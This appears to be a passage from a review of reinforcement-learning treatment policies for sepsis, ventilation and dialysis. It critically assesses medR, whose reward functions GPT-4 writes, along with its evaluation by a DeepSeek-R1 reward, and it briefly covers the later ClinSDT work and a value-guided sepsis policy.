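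The program that Xu and colleagues ran may have differed from the printed version, since the printed version uses a quantity it never defines. Their training method also keeps the policy close to what doctors did, which would prevent the most extreme results. Still, the language model was instructed to balance the components so that none overpowered the others, and it doesn't seem to have done so.

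#### Results judged by another model's reward

Xu and colleagues tested the method on sepsis, mechanical ventilation and dialysis. To compare policies, they needed one reward for all of them, and they had a different language model, DeepSeek-R1, write it. Weighted importance sampling gave these estimates, where higher is better:

| Policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
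| Doctors | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Trained on survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Trained on a hand-written reward for each step | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| *medR*, with GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

The improvements of *medR* over doctors look large, at 77%, 67% and 60%, but the hand-written reward achieves most of the same improvement for sepsis, and their confidence intervals overlap. For dialysis, *medR* is almost level with the survival reward, and its interval runs from −52.7 to −16.5. Ventilation is the only task where *medR* clearly beats both other rewards.

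Among the sepsis patients who survived, the *medR* policy matched doctors' actions 27.7% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the hand-written reward. The scores in the table also depend on how DeepSeek-R1 rates treatments. If both language models were trained on similar medical texts, they may make the same mistakes, and a high score would partly reflect their agreement.

Xu and colleagues also tried having a language model divide a fixed total among the steps of each stay, +15 if the patient survived and −15 if the patient died. They found that it did this poorly and concluded that language models are better at writing a reward within a given structure. In *medR*, people therefore still choose the structure and the tests, while the language model chooses the weights. One advantage is that doctors can read the finished program and object to a particular line, such as the hourly penalty for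 vasopressors.

### Language models without a new reward

Some of the newest sepsis work uses language models but doesn't get the reward from them. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) combines a language model with values learned from patients' outcomes. The language model writes its explanation only after the system has selected a treatment, so the explanation can't influence the choice. That safeguard is useful, but the policy still depends on which outcomes the researchers chose to count.

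*ClinSDT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites *medR* but uses a language model only to encode short descriptions of the patient's condition, recent response and main risks. Its reward is the fall in SAPS-II, a score of how severely ill a patient is, from one step to the next. Ignoring discounting, a patient's total reward is the first score minus the last. The formula has no separate term for death, so a patient whose score improved before they died could have the same total as one who went home.
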